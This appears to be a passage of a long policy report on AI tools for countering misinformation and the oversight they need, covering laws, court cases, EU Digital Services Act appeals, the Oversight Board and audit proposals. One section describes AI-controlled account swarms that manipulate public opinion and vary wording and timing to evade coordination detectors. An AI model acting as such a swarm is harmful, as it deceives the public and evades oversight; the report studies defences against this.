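### Military tools against "cognitive warfare"

NATO and its member states use the term "cognitive warfare" for campaigns, short of armed conflict, that try to change the attitudes and behaviour of a whole population through manipulative messages. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) reviews the AI defences that researchers and officials have proposed. The three Leiden University scholars did the work as part of ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research programme, and the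 proposals they examine include the programme's own plan for an early-warning system.

The mildest tools only monitor content. Teams at Johns Hopkins University and Imperial College London proposed a system that would analyse text, images and video across many platforms for NATO, track suspicious activity and trace its origin. Such a system also needs data on allies and bystanders to learn how an adversary's account differs from theirs, so it intrudes on the privacy of people uninvolved in any campaign. It will also wrongly flag some of them. Campaign posts are a small share of all posts, so even a low false positive rate could flag more bystanders than adversaries, as with automated moderation.

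Other proposals would have AI write and distribute factual replies, attach warning labels, or reduce the reach of false stories. The most invasive would let a military team of people and machines take down messages and ban or punish the people who posted them, as a last resort. Platforms already do most of this, but their users have accepted a contract and can leave. Users would have no contract with the military, and its system would work best if it covered every platform, which would make it hard to leave.

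These tools also affect freedom of expression. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict speech only by law, and only when the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose such as national security or health. Lahmann and colleagues conclude from the case law that a state can't ban a statement just because it is untrue. They argue that even monitoring affects speech, because an official who sees a post flagged as hostile has a reason to act, and people tend to defer to a machine's output. They also argue that a people's collective right to govern itself depends on voters choosing their own sources, including bad ones.

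A state that restricts speech must show a direct connection between the speech and the threat, but the evidence from two recent elections is weak. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the pro-EU candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, but the recording may not have been the reason. In polls before the vote, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and Russia had been trying to influence the country for years. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate. Lahmann and colleagues accept that Russia ran the campaign but doubt that anyone can separate its effect from public anger at the main parties.

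They therefore turn to the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows a state to act on an identified risk before scientists can measure it. The legal scholar Martin Husovec objects that this could hand regulators broad political power over speech. As a compromise, Lahmann and colleagues suggest that a law could permit AI-assisted intervention only after an authority declares a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health. That would limit how often the state intervenes, but it wouldn't improve the state's judgments. A pandemic would meet the condition, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Facebook treated the open question of the virus's origin as settled.

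### Catching swarms without judging opinions

One way to avoid judging what is true is to target fake accounts instead. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal, vary their wording, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. The human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back.

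Their main defence is software that watches for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. It would examine who is posting and how they coordinate, regardless of their opinions, so nobody has to decide what is true. They would also strengthen proof that a real person is behind an account, with a way to verify people who need to stay anonymous. Users could choose to run a filter that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Platforms that flag an account would have to tell its owner promptly, so that the owner can contest a mistake.

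The distinction between coordination and opinion is sound when the evidence shows who controls the accounts. If one operator runs 3,000 fake accounts, a platform can remove them all without reading their posts. The distinction is much weaker when the only evidence is that accounts behave alike. If 300 of the nurse's neighbours copy the same leaflet about lead on one evening, they will look like a crude botnet. The No Kings coalition lost its Instagram account in a similar way, when legitimate software made it resemble a bot on the day of its protests.

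This problem will get worse as swarms improve, because they will vary their wording and timing, which defeats detectors that look for synchronised posting. Schroeder and colleagues suggest also watching for "narrative-alignment drifts", in which accounts' stories grow more alike. But that requires reading what people say, and a successful opposition movement will show the same drift. A government that controlled the detector could call its critics inauthentic without ruling on whether they were right.

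Schroeder and colleagues see this danger most clearly in another of their proposals, AI agents that would post clearly labelled counter-messages. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use it to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and a watermark on every message. They also suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse to install detectors. That might get companies that ignore voluntary codes to install them, but whoever decides which platforms have complied would gain power over all the platforms.

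### Laws that name the truth

More than half the world's countries had laws against false or malicious online information by the start of 2024, according to a count cited in *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026). Another study it cites found that 91 such laws were passed between 2016 and 2022. These laws differ widely, and the most important difference is who decides that a claim is false.

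In 2017 Germany required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and other unlawful ones within a week. The law enforced existing limits on speech. The same year Russia amended its information law to let a government agency decide whether news was false and order news aggregators to stop distributing it. Meese and Tan report similar laws in Pakistan and Turkey.

India came close to an official truth of this kind. In April 2023 the government changed its internet rules so that its own fact-check unit could mark online content about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. Platforms that left marked content up risked losing their legal protection against liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued. Two Bombay High Court judges disagreed with each other in January 2024, and in March the government named its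 unit anyway. The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day. In September 2024, after a third judge sided with the challengers, the High Court struck the rule down, partly because words such as "misleading" were too vague. A plainer fault was that the rule made the government the judge of claims about itself.

Australia's government tried a more indirect approach with a 2024 bill that would have let the media regulator demand records from platforms and enforce codes of practice, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover. The regulator could not have ordered a platform to remove a particular post. An earlier draft had exempted content authorised by the government, but the final bill dropped this double standard. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it could not get it through the Senate.

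A government with no power over individual posts can still change what platforms remove by threatening large fines. Suppose a platform loses four times as much by removing a true claim as by leaving up a false one. It should then remove a claim only if it is more than 80% sure that the claim is false. If the threat of a fine quadruples the loss from leaving up a false claim, and mistaken removals carry no penalty, the threshold falls to 50%. The platform will then remove many more true claims, because the law penalises only one kind of mistake.

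Older laws often avoid this problem because they punish a specific deception. In September 2024 the US communications regulator fined a political consultant $6 million over robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. The fine did not require an official position on any political question. Meese and Tan think such laws can often deal with false information while leaving room for free speech, though they doubt that any law, old or new, will be enough alone.

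### When the fact-checkers work for the regime

*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026), a commentary that draws on other people's research, takes its main examples from Russia and Iran. The Russian state backs "War on Fakes", a project that uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismiss the rest. The state also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network. In Iran, fact-checkers tied to the regime correctly identified AI-altered photographs of protests, then cited them as proof of the false claim that the protests were staged.

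Governments can also use crowdsourced moderation. During the pandemic, a Russian state project called Coronafake asked users to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures. Like Community Notes, it relied on volunteers, but the state decided what counted as false, so in practice the volunteers were reporting dissent.

Language models can apply the same standard in every answer. Asmolov cites tests from early 2025 in which Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war and about Chinese politics, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, avoided sensitive Chinese subjects. He suggests that Russian and Chinese models protect each other's governments. The evidence for that is mixed, since the headline of the news report he relies on calls DeepSeek "fairly straightforward about the war in Ukraine". The tests are also old, and journalists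 ran them on a small scale. A law that Russia has begun drafting to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude matters more for the future, because users who doubt one chatbot could then ask only others that the state permits.

Asmolov proposes that AI systems present competing interpretations and separate them from verified facts, instead of issuing verdicts. He admits that this is largely untested. It would make a chatbot less useful as an official mouthpiece, but somebody would still have to decide which facts count as verified. It may also do little against a regime that wants confusion. The Iranian fact-checkers only needed to make people doubt photographs of real protests, not persuade them of a rival account.

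### Private pressure: *Murthy v. Missouri*

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about what officials say to platforms in private. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022, alleging that the White House, health agencies, the FBI and the election-security agency CISA had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Their evidence included emails in which White House aides demanded that Facebook act against vaccine posts, while other officials talked publicly about changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits.

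The government replied that officials, like anyone else, may try to persuade a company, and that the platforms often refused. Some contact is also useful, because a platform can't know that a post gives the wrong polling hours unless somebody at the election office tells it.

In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred much of this contact. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had probably coerced or strongly encouraged platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw out the order on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to sue), which requires a harm that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of the contacts, so the plaintiffs couldn't trace the restrictions on their posts to particular officials. They also hadn't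 shown that officials were likely to cause new restrictions. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought one plaintiff had shown enough to sue and that officials had coerced Facebook.

The majority did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, so it is wrong to say that the Court cleared the Biden administration or that the case proved a censorship scheme. The legal limit is fairly clear. A month earlier, in a case about a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech for them.

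Two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months in 2021 over COVID-19 posts, and that the pressure was wrong. He also wrote that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own.

Automation makes the standing problem harder. Suppose an official persuades a company to lower its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80. At those thresholds, the invented classifier flagged 495 and 4,950 acceptable posts per million, so nine in ten of the acceptable posts removed after the change would come down because of the official. No email would name the people who wrote them, so they could show this only if the company had kept its scores and a court made it hand them over. A court that requires each plaintiff to trace a removal to an official will rarely hear such a case. Brazil's electoral court, by contrast,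 gave its orders to Meta openly and attached a stated fine, so both campaigns and the company could contest them.

### Punishing the people who moderate

President Trump's second administration says it is ending this kind of censorship. A January 2025 executive order described the previous government's work on misinformation as a way to make platforms suppress speech. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the July 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia against the State Department's visa bans, describes what followed. Pressure on misinformation researchers had begun earlier. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its research was censorship, and the observatory lost its funding and leadership, then wound down.

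In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans. Most of the examples in an internal memo were acts of state power, such as threatening arrests or fining American platforms. In July the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several colleagues and some family members. In December it sent a cable instructing consular officers to search visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, or trust and safety work, and to pursue a finding that such applicants were ineligible.

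Later that month Rubio barred five people. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had warned Elon Musk of penalties if X did not curb illegal content. The other four worked for private organisations. Imran Ahmed's group had published research on hate and disinformation and urged advertisers to act on it. Clare Melford's group had rated news sites for their risk of disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg worked for HateAid, a German charity that helps targets of online abuse. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable.

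The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. The government's lawyers argued that the policy covered only people who help foreign governments censor, and that a person who merely argued for moderation had nothing to fear. They also argued that courts should defer to the Secretary of State on immigration. Chief Judge James Boasberg asked how that description of the policy fit the private researchers on the list. The lawyers replied that they lacked the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases.

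On 14 July Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it punished one side of a public debate. A foreigner who argued for *less* moderation had no comparable reason to worry. He accepted that the United States has a legitimate interest in acting against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech, and thought Breton's was "at most a closer case". But he did not consider reports, ratings and advocacy to be state power, whatever the department called them. The department had reportedly looked for evidence that European countries were using the EU's Digital Services Act to censor online content, and found none.

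Because of the policy, some of the coalition's members had already stopped travelling, speaking in public or contributing to its reports, and the coalition had suspended its events in the United States. Techdirt quotes the ruling's account of Emma Briant, a British professor at Notre Dame, who said she censored her own writing and weighed speaking invitations against the risk of deportation.

The ruling is preliminary and may not survive in full. Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit (2026), the appeals court above Boasberg's, wrote in a June opinion on economic sanctions that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. Boasberg's ruling does not directly conflict with this, because it rests on the rights of an American coalition and also concerns people who already live in the United States. But his reasoning would help a researcher in Berlin only if an American organisation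 worked with her. According to the case page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the suspension is in force and a request to clarify the order is pending.

Boasberg relied on the Supreme Court's 2024 principle that a government may not change what private parties say to get the balance of opinion it prefers. That principle also supports the complaint in *Murthy*, and anyone who accepts it in one case should accept it in the other. The cases differed mainly in their proof. The State Department announced its policy, named its targets and gave its reasons, so the coalition could show who had harmed its members and how. Plaintiffs have far less evidence when a government pressures a platform quietly.

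### Telling a warning from an order

A government may well know something the public needs to hear, and a health ministry should be free to say that bleach is poisonous. Four safeguards keep such a warning from becoming censorship.

The government should speak in its own name and put its requests to platforms in writing where the public can read them. This would not hinder an election office that reports a post giving the wrong closing time for polls. Security cases may need an exception, but it should expire so that the request later becomes public.

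A platform has to be able to refuse a government request without being punished. A threat may be implied, so it matters whether the official who asks also has power over the company's fines, taxes or mergers. The same applies to power over visas and research grants.

**Judicial review.** An independent court must be able to overturn the decision, and someone must be able to bring the case. *Murthy* shows that a right to sue does little for people who can't find out what happened. Speakers therefore need notice that an official was involved, and the company must keep the records that would prove it.

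A law that authorizes a government to run or direct the system should name a specific harm, such as a false polling time or an impersonated candidate, and require evidence that the post could cause it. India's rule on claims about the government's business fails this test, as would any general ban on misinformation.

None of these safeguards works where contradicting the government is a crime. Even if Russia's official fact-checkers signed every post and forced nobody to read them, people there have faced up to 15 years in prison since March 2022 for spreading "false information" about the army. A public warning is safe only if people can answer it. If the water authority replies under the nurse's post in its own name and says where it took its samples, her neighbours can see that it tested only the newer pipes, and she can say so.

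## What oversight could keep these systems from becoming censors?

When the water authority answers the nurse in public, her neighbours can judge the answer, but they can't judge a classifier's score or an unannounced removal. Somebody has to check those decisions for them, with enough information to find the mistakes and enough power to get them reversed.

### What a legitimate system owes the speaker

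Oversight could start from international human rights law. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, for a listed purpose such as public health, and no further than that purpose requires. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) (Wisniak, 2025), accepts that platforms may set stricter rules than a state could, but argues that those rules should still be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

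A system that polices misinformation should let speakers read its rules before they post. Nobody with a stake in a claim should decide whether it is true. When the system restricts a post, the speaker should get a reason specific enough to answer and a real chance to contest the decision. Someone outside the company should also be able to inspect the decision and have it corrected.

Accuracy alone doesn't meet these demands. Wisniak cites the researcher Tao Huang, who argues that an overall accuracy score lumps easy cases together with hard ones. A post with the wrong polling hours calls for a fast, correct response, but a post like the nurse's calls for reasons and a hearing, because the accepted view may be wrong or there may not be one yet. Even if the water authority ran the software and happened to be right about her street, she would have no grounds to trust its next decision.

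### Who appeals, and how often they win

The European Union publishes the largest figures on appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Without these complaints, nearly 50 million mistaken or doubtful decisions would have stood.

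That doesn't mean 30% of all decisions are mistakes, because a reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal. This formula links errors among appealed decisions to errors among all decisions:

odds that any decision was wrong = odds that an appealed decision was wrong × (*r* / *w*),

where *r* is the share of rightly sanctioned people who appeal and *w* is the share of wrongly sanctioned people who do. If platforms reversed exactly the appealed decisions that were wrong, the odds for appealed decisions are 30 to 70. The error rate for all decisions then depends on a ratio that nobody has published.

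| How likely wronged users are to appeal, compared with rightly sanctioned ones | Share of all decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten times as likely | 4% |
| Three times as likely | 13% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| Half as likely | 46% |

The last row may look odd, but spammers can automate their appeals while an ordinary user shrugs and leaves.

A user whose appeal to the platform fails can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers such disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The Centre received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. In the 2,907 cases where it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In another 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre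 found for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions if defaults count as wins, and 59% if defaults are excluded. Wins on the merits made up 17% of all decisions.

The Centre reviewed 310 complaints that a platform had left misinformation up and agreed with the platform in 69% of them, compared with only 30% for hate speech. It also upheld all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed. Twelve cases are too few to show that wrongful removals are rare, particularly since platforms failed to supply the post in about two-thirds of all removal disputes. The Centre mainly asks whether a platform followed its own policy, with some regard to human rights, so it might well have upheld a removal under Facebook's 2021 rule against calling COVID-19 man-made, even though the rule itself was at fault.

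Appeals can also restrict speech. Of the eligible disputes, 44% concerned suspended accounts, 39% came from users who wanted somebody else's post taken down, and 16% came from users who wanted their own post restored. The Centre overruled about 1,350 decisions to leave a post up and about 300 removals, partly because campaign groups reported hate speech in bulk. Many of the posts it ruled against were vile, but an appeals body will mostly recommend removals if most of its cases come from people who want them.

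Users who win may also see no change, because the Centre's decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with it in good faith. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil-society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Decisions took 65 days on average. Users must fill in the form in one of seven languages, although the EU has 24 official ones. Until March 2026, they could not challenge a demotion or a warning screen, which are the usual penalties for misinformation.

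### Human review that isn't a rubber stamp

Judging by the Commission's figures, platforms could afford to meet EFF's demand that people decide all appeals. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each of the 165 million appeals, the work would take 8.25 million hours, or about 2,400 full-time staff over two years for all platforms in the EU combined. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,100 staff. Managers, training and cover for small languages would add to the cost, but the companies could still afford it.

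The harder problem is that people tend to agree with the computer. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises doctors, and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice. A moderator working to a quota has less time and training than a doctor, and sees the software's score before judging the post. Platforms could reduce this effect by hiding the score until the moderator has given a verdict, and by mixing in posts the software never flagged, so that moderators can't assume every post in the queue was flagged.

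Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and bars them from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means." The Act does not specify how much the staff must do. A reviewer who spends nine seconds confirming each automated decision arguably satisfies the wording.

Wisniak would let language models sort appeals and explain the rules to users, but not decide the appeals, since one model reviewing another can keep confirming the same mistake. The explanations also need checking, because a model can give a fluent reason that has little to do with what produced its score. The nurse might read that her post "contradicts official guidance" when the word "poisoning" had pushed it over the threshold, and then waste her appeal arguing the wrong point.

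Reviews also have to be timely. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written after Meta suspended the No Kings account, McSherry (2026) accepts that large platforms cannot combine perfect moderation with swift appeals, but expects powerful ones to get reasonably close, especially around a vote. Platforms could make delays less harmful to users by restoring a post while its appeal is pending, with a notice that it is under review. Scammers would then appeal every removal to keep their posts up longer, so a platform would have to limit this to accounts with a clean record. It would also have to exclude claims that could injure someone within days. New users would not qualify because they have no record.

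### The Oversight Board and the faked councillor

The best-known outside reviewer is the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts. According to *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta's page on one of the Board's cases, Meta carries out a decision within seven days and, where technically and operationally possible, acts on identical posts in the same context. It considers the Board's broader recommendations separately and may decline them.

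The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) shows what the Board adds and how late it gets involved. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported it. Meta's systems didn't send their reports to a human reviewer, and no one reviewed their appeals either. The second person then appealed to the Board. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and didn't need a label identifying it as AI-made.

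On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech, not as misinformation. The majority held that its words accuse refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech should have a higher threshold for removal.

On misinformation, most members would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some preferred a milder label. Others would have removed it, because the harm was grave and Meta seldom applies its labels. The Board had complained about this before. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, labels depend on users admitting that they used AI, or on escalation to specialists, which rarely happens.

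The majority sensibly holds that a false video of a politician usually calls for a label telling viewers it is false, and that removal requires some further harm. But its reason for removal doesn't depend on the video being fake. This means a genuine recording of a councillor saying the same words might also break the rule unless Meta made an exception for news, even though voters would have a strong interest in seeing it.

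Unlike a classifier, the decision sets out its reasons and dissents, so outsiders can dispute each step. But this kind of review is slow and covers few cases. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) dates the Board's selection of the case to 21 May, so the ruling came 119 days later, some ten months after the post. The Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) explains that it can't hear every appeal and gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise questions about Meta's policies, so a nurse with 200 followers would probably not qualify. The Board also has no authority over X, TikTok or YouTube.

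### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Act covers many companies and relies on routine duties more than on landmark rulings.

| Duty | What the company must do | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Tell users which rule it applied to their post and whether software was involved | All services that host posts |
| Complaints | Hear challenges free of charge, with qualified staff | Online platforms, except small firms |
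| Out-of-court settlement | Engage in good faith with a certified dispute body | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Risk assessment | Study each year how the service could harm the public, including free expression, and reduce those risks | The largest platforms and search engines |
| Independent audit | Pay an outside firm to check compliance each year | The largest platforms and search engines |
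| Researcher access | Give vetted researchers data on systemic risks | The largest platforms and search engines |

The Commission itself supervises the largest services, those that a tenth of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. OpenAI must therefore assess whether ChatGPT's answers distort public debate, but that assessment would not give the nurse a way to contest an answer about her.

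Enforcement has been slow. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* identifies this as the first decision against a company for breaking the Act. X had sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. The Commission also faulted X's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers public data. It did not fine X for leaving any opinion or false claim online.

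The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises legally binding, giving the company four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who challenge a removal or demotion will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files. The nurse, for example, could attach a laboratory result. This basic feature required a case lasting nearly three years from opening to deadline, which shows how little pressure platforms feel to hear users out. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") on the German site netzpolitik.org, objects that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

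Risk assessment also has a weakness, since companies assess themselves. The European Commission alleges in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) that the danger from scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Millions of these advertisements had reached users billions of times. Meta can still contest the finding, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

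### Does the Act itself cause over-removal?

Critics say that laws like this one push platforms to delete too much. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* argues that online safety laws may contain language supporting free expression, but their enforcement provisions concentrate on moderation, so a platform without clear guidance may remove lawful posts to be safe. Electron Libre, a French news site, takes the Commission's own figures as a sign that the Act has made automated moderation stricter.

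Virkkunen (2026), an executive vice-president of the Commission, answered the charge of censorship in the European Parliament. She said that the Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and a few other EU laws, and that its requirements for platforms to explain their decisions and allow appeals have already led to millions of posts being restored. The Commission adds that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, not the law.

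That 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a platform worried about its risk assessment can tighten its own terms, and every resulting removal will count as the company's choice. The 50 million reversals are also ambiguous. They would appear if the Act caused mistakes and then repaired some of them, or if it merely exposed mistakes that platforms had always made. Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking how the same platform treated similar French-language posts in France and in Quebec, before and after a duty took effect.

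The incentives lean towards removing too much. The cases against Meta over scams and against X over checkmarks faulted them for protecting users too little. None of the enforcement actions described here accused a company of deleting too much lawful speech, although the findings on Meta's appeals did help people whose posts it had removed. The remedies for scams include better detection of fake accounts that post in volume. Fraud is a far better target than opinion, but Meta's defences against automated traffic also took down the No Kings account.

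The Commission could correct this without a new law, because risk assessments must already cover free expression. It could treat a high rate of wrongful removals as a failure to reduce risk and fine platforms for it on the same scale. In the example where fines lowered a platform's threshold for removing a claim from 80% certainty to 50%, a penalty that also quadrupled the cost of mistaken removals would return the threshold to 80%.

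### Audits with and without the company's help

Outsiders have learned far more about Community Notes than about any comparable system, because X publishes the code and the ratings. Researchers have rebuilt the formula and simulated attacks on it, and X has since fixed some of the weaknesses. Auditors of commercial moderation services could only send in text and compare the scores, and the Oversight Board had to judge Meta's notes programme mostly from X's data.

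Openness has drawbacks. A published formula helps people who want to manipulate it, and understanding it takes statistical skill, so most users depend on a few specialists who may lose interest or funding. Publishing code also reveals little about what a model such as X's Community Writer learned in training.

Auditors required by the Digital Services Act can examine companies from the inside, which outside researchers can't do. But each company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could appoint the auditor and bill the company.

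In July 2026, EFF recommended that companies regularly test their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and audit any outside supplier to the same standard. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, standards from civil-society groups under which companies should remove posts automatically only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, directly or in effect.

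ECNL agrees on that last point and adds a check before launch. Wisniak wants the law to require human rights impact assessments from both the model's developer and the platform that uses it, open to public review and repeated as the system changes. She is particularly concerned about platforms that rent the same few models. A bias from training can then spread to all of them, and when a mistake is discovered, the platform and the developer can each blame the other. She proposes that platforms write performance standards, audit rights and liability into the contract, and use several models. Using several models will help only if they make different mistakes.

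### Letting users set the standard

Audits can show that a system applies its standard badly, but they don't settle who should choose the standard. One proposal is to hand disputed posts to a jury of ordinary users. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and varied whether they were attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries and algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to seem the most legitimate. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

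This finding makes it less likely that the right procedure will end the argument, but it doesn't rule out juries. The experiment measured first impressions of a description, and people who have sat on a jury, or won a case before one, might feel differently. Whether people like a process also doesn't determine whether it is fair.

Juries also take a lot of time. Twelve people who each spend 20 minutes on a post spend four hours in total, so juries for all 165 million European appeals would take 660 million hours. They make sense only for hard cases or for random checks on other reviewers. Small groups would often have no one on a jury. If 2% of users speak a language or know a subject, such as water chemistry, a random jury of twelve has a 78% chance of including none of them.

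Public deliberation can help set the rules for moderation, but not judge individual posts. A random sample of people reads briefing material, questions experts, talks in small groups and then votes. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberation on bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Such a forum could decide whether a platform should remove, label or leave alone claims that officials deny and nobody has tested. It could not keep up with new rumours, and the company still writes the question and can ignore the answer. Wisniak suggests that language models could summarise and group what participants say. She also warns that the people who train such models mostly come from well-off technical backgrounds, so the summaries may leave out the views that deliberation was supposed to bring in.

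If each user controls their own filter, people don't have to agree on what to hide. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to design such a tool for Instagram over three rounds of surveys. The activists most wanted it for conversations, such as comments, and for algorithmic feeds. They wanted to be able to see what the filter had done, and undo it, on every screen. The paper also cites a survey of 984 American adults, who preferred personal tools to platform-wide moderation for posts that break social norms.

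Filters appeal to defenders of free speech because a post hidden from one reader stays visible to everyone else. But they work better against hate speech than against misinformation. Targets of abuse know what they don't want to see, whereas a person who could recognise every false claim wouldn't need a filter. When He, Horne and Nevo let people choose a fact-checking bot, most chose one that shared their politics, and they would probably choose filters the same way. Filters also do nothing for people harmed by what others believe, such as a child whose parents have filtered out vaccine advice. Most users never open the settings page, so the company's default would still decide what they see. If half the nurse's neighbours picked "official sources only", she would never learn why they hadn't read her warning.

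### What to publish every quarter

Platforms already publish many counts of their own activity. A regulator, or researchers with access, could publish a shorter set of figures that would show whether a system suppresses acceptable speech.

**False positives by language.** According to EFF, the documents that Frances Haugen leaked showed that Meta's algorithms for terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure must be a share of the posts the algorithms acted on, since they didn't delete three-quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts. An average across languages can hide a failure that large. If 2% of removals are in a language with that error rate and 5% of the rest are wrong, the overall error rate is 6.4%, close to 5%. Finding this kind of problem doesn't take a huge sample, even in a small language. If a system wrongly flags none of 300 acceptable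 posts, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate in that language is under 1%.

Measuring false positives by political side takes more work, because somebody has to write matched posts that help each side and rest on equally good evidence. A tester needs about 2,300 true posts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a 1% false positive rate for one side and 2% for the other.

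Platforms should report the median time to reversal, which shows what a typical user experiences, and the time for the slowest tenth of cases, which also matters, especially near an election. They should also report how much of a post's likely audience had moved on before the post was restored, how many people appealed, how many of those appeals a person decided, and how many decisions proved wrong in a random sample of those nobody appealed. That sample would remove the guesswork from the formula for appeals.

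Checking whether a platform's stated reasons for removing posts are true is more useful than measuring the percentage of removals it explains. Nearly every removal in the EU should come with a statement of reasons, so that percentage would soon reach 100 and mean little. If the platform tells the nurse that it acted on her sentence about a cover-up, a tester can delete that sentence and run the post through the system again. If the score barely moves, the explanation was wrong.

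**Planted test cases.** A regulator could require platforms to run test posts through the live system without showing them to the public. The set should include true claims that sound false, false claims that sound official, satire, and posts that quote a falsehood in order to correct it. It should also include unsettled claims, like the nurse's, which the system should leave up without calling them false. The same posts can go to human reviewers with a misleading machine score attached, to measure how often reviewers simply agree with it.

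The tester should repeat the test whenever a platform changes its model. The test posts have to stay secret until the round is over, or companies will tune their systems to pass. The tester should then publish all the posts, with the answers it counted as right and the evidence for each, so that a chemist who knows which pipes the authority tested can dispute an answer.
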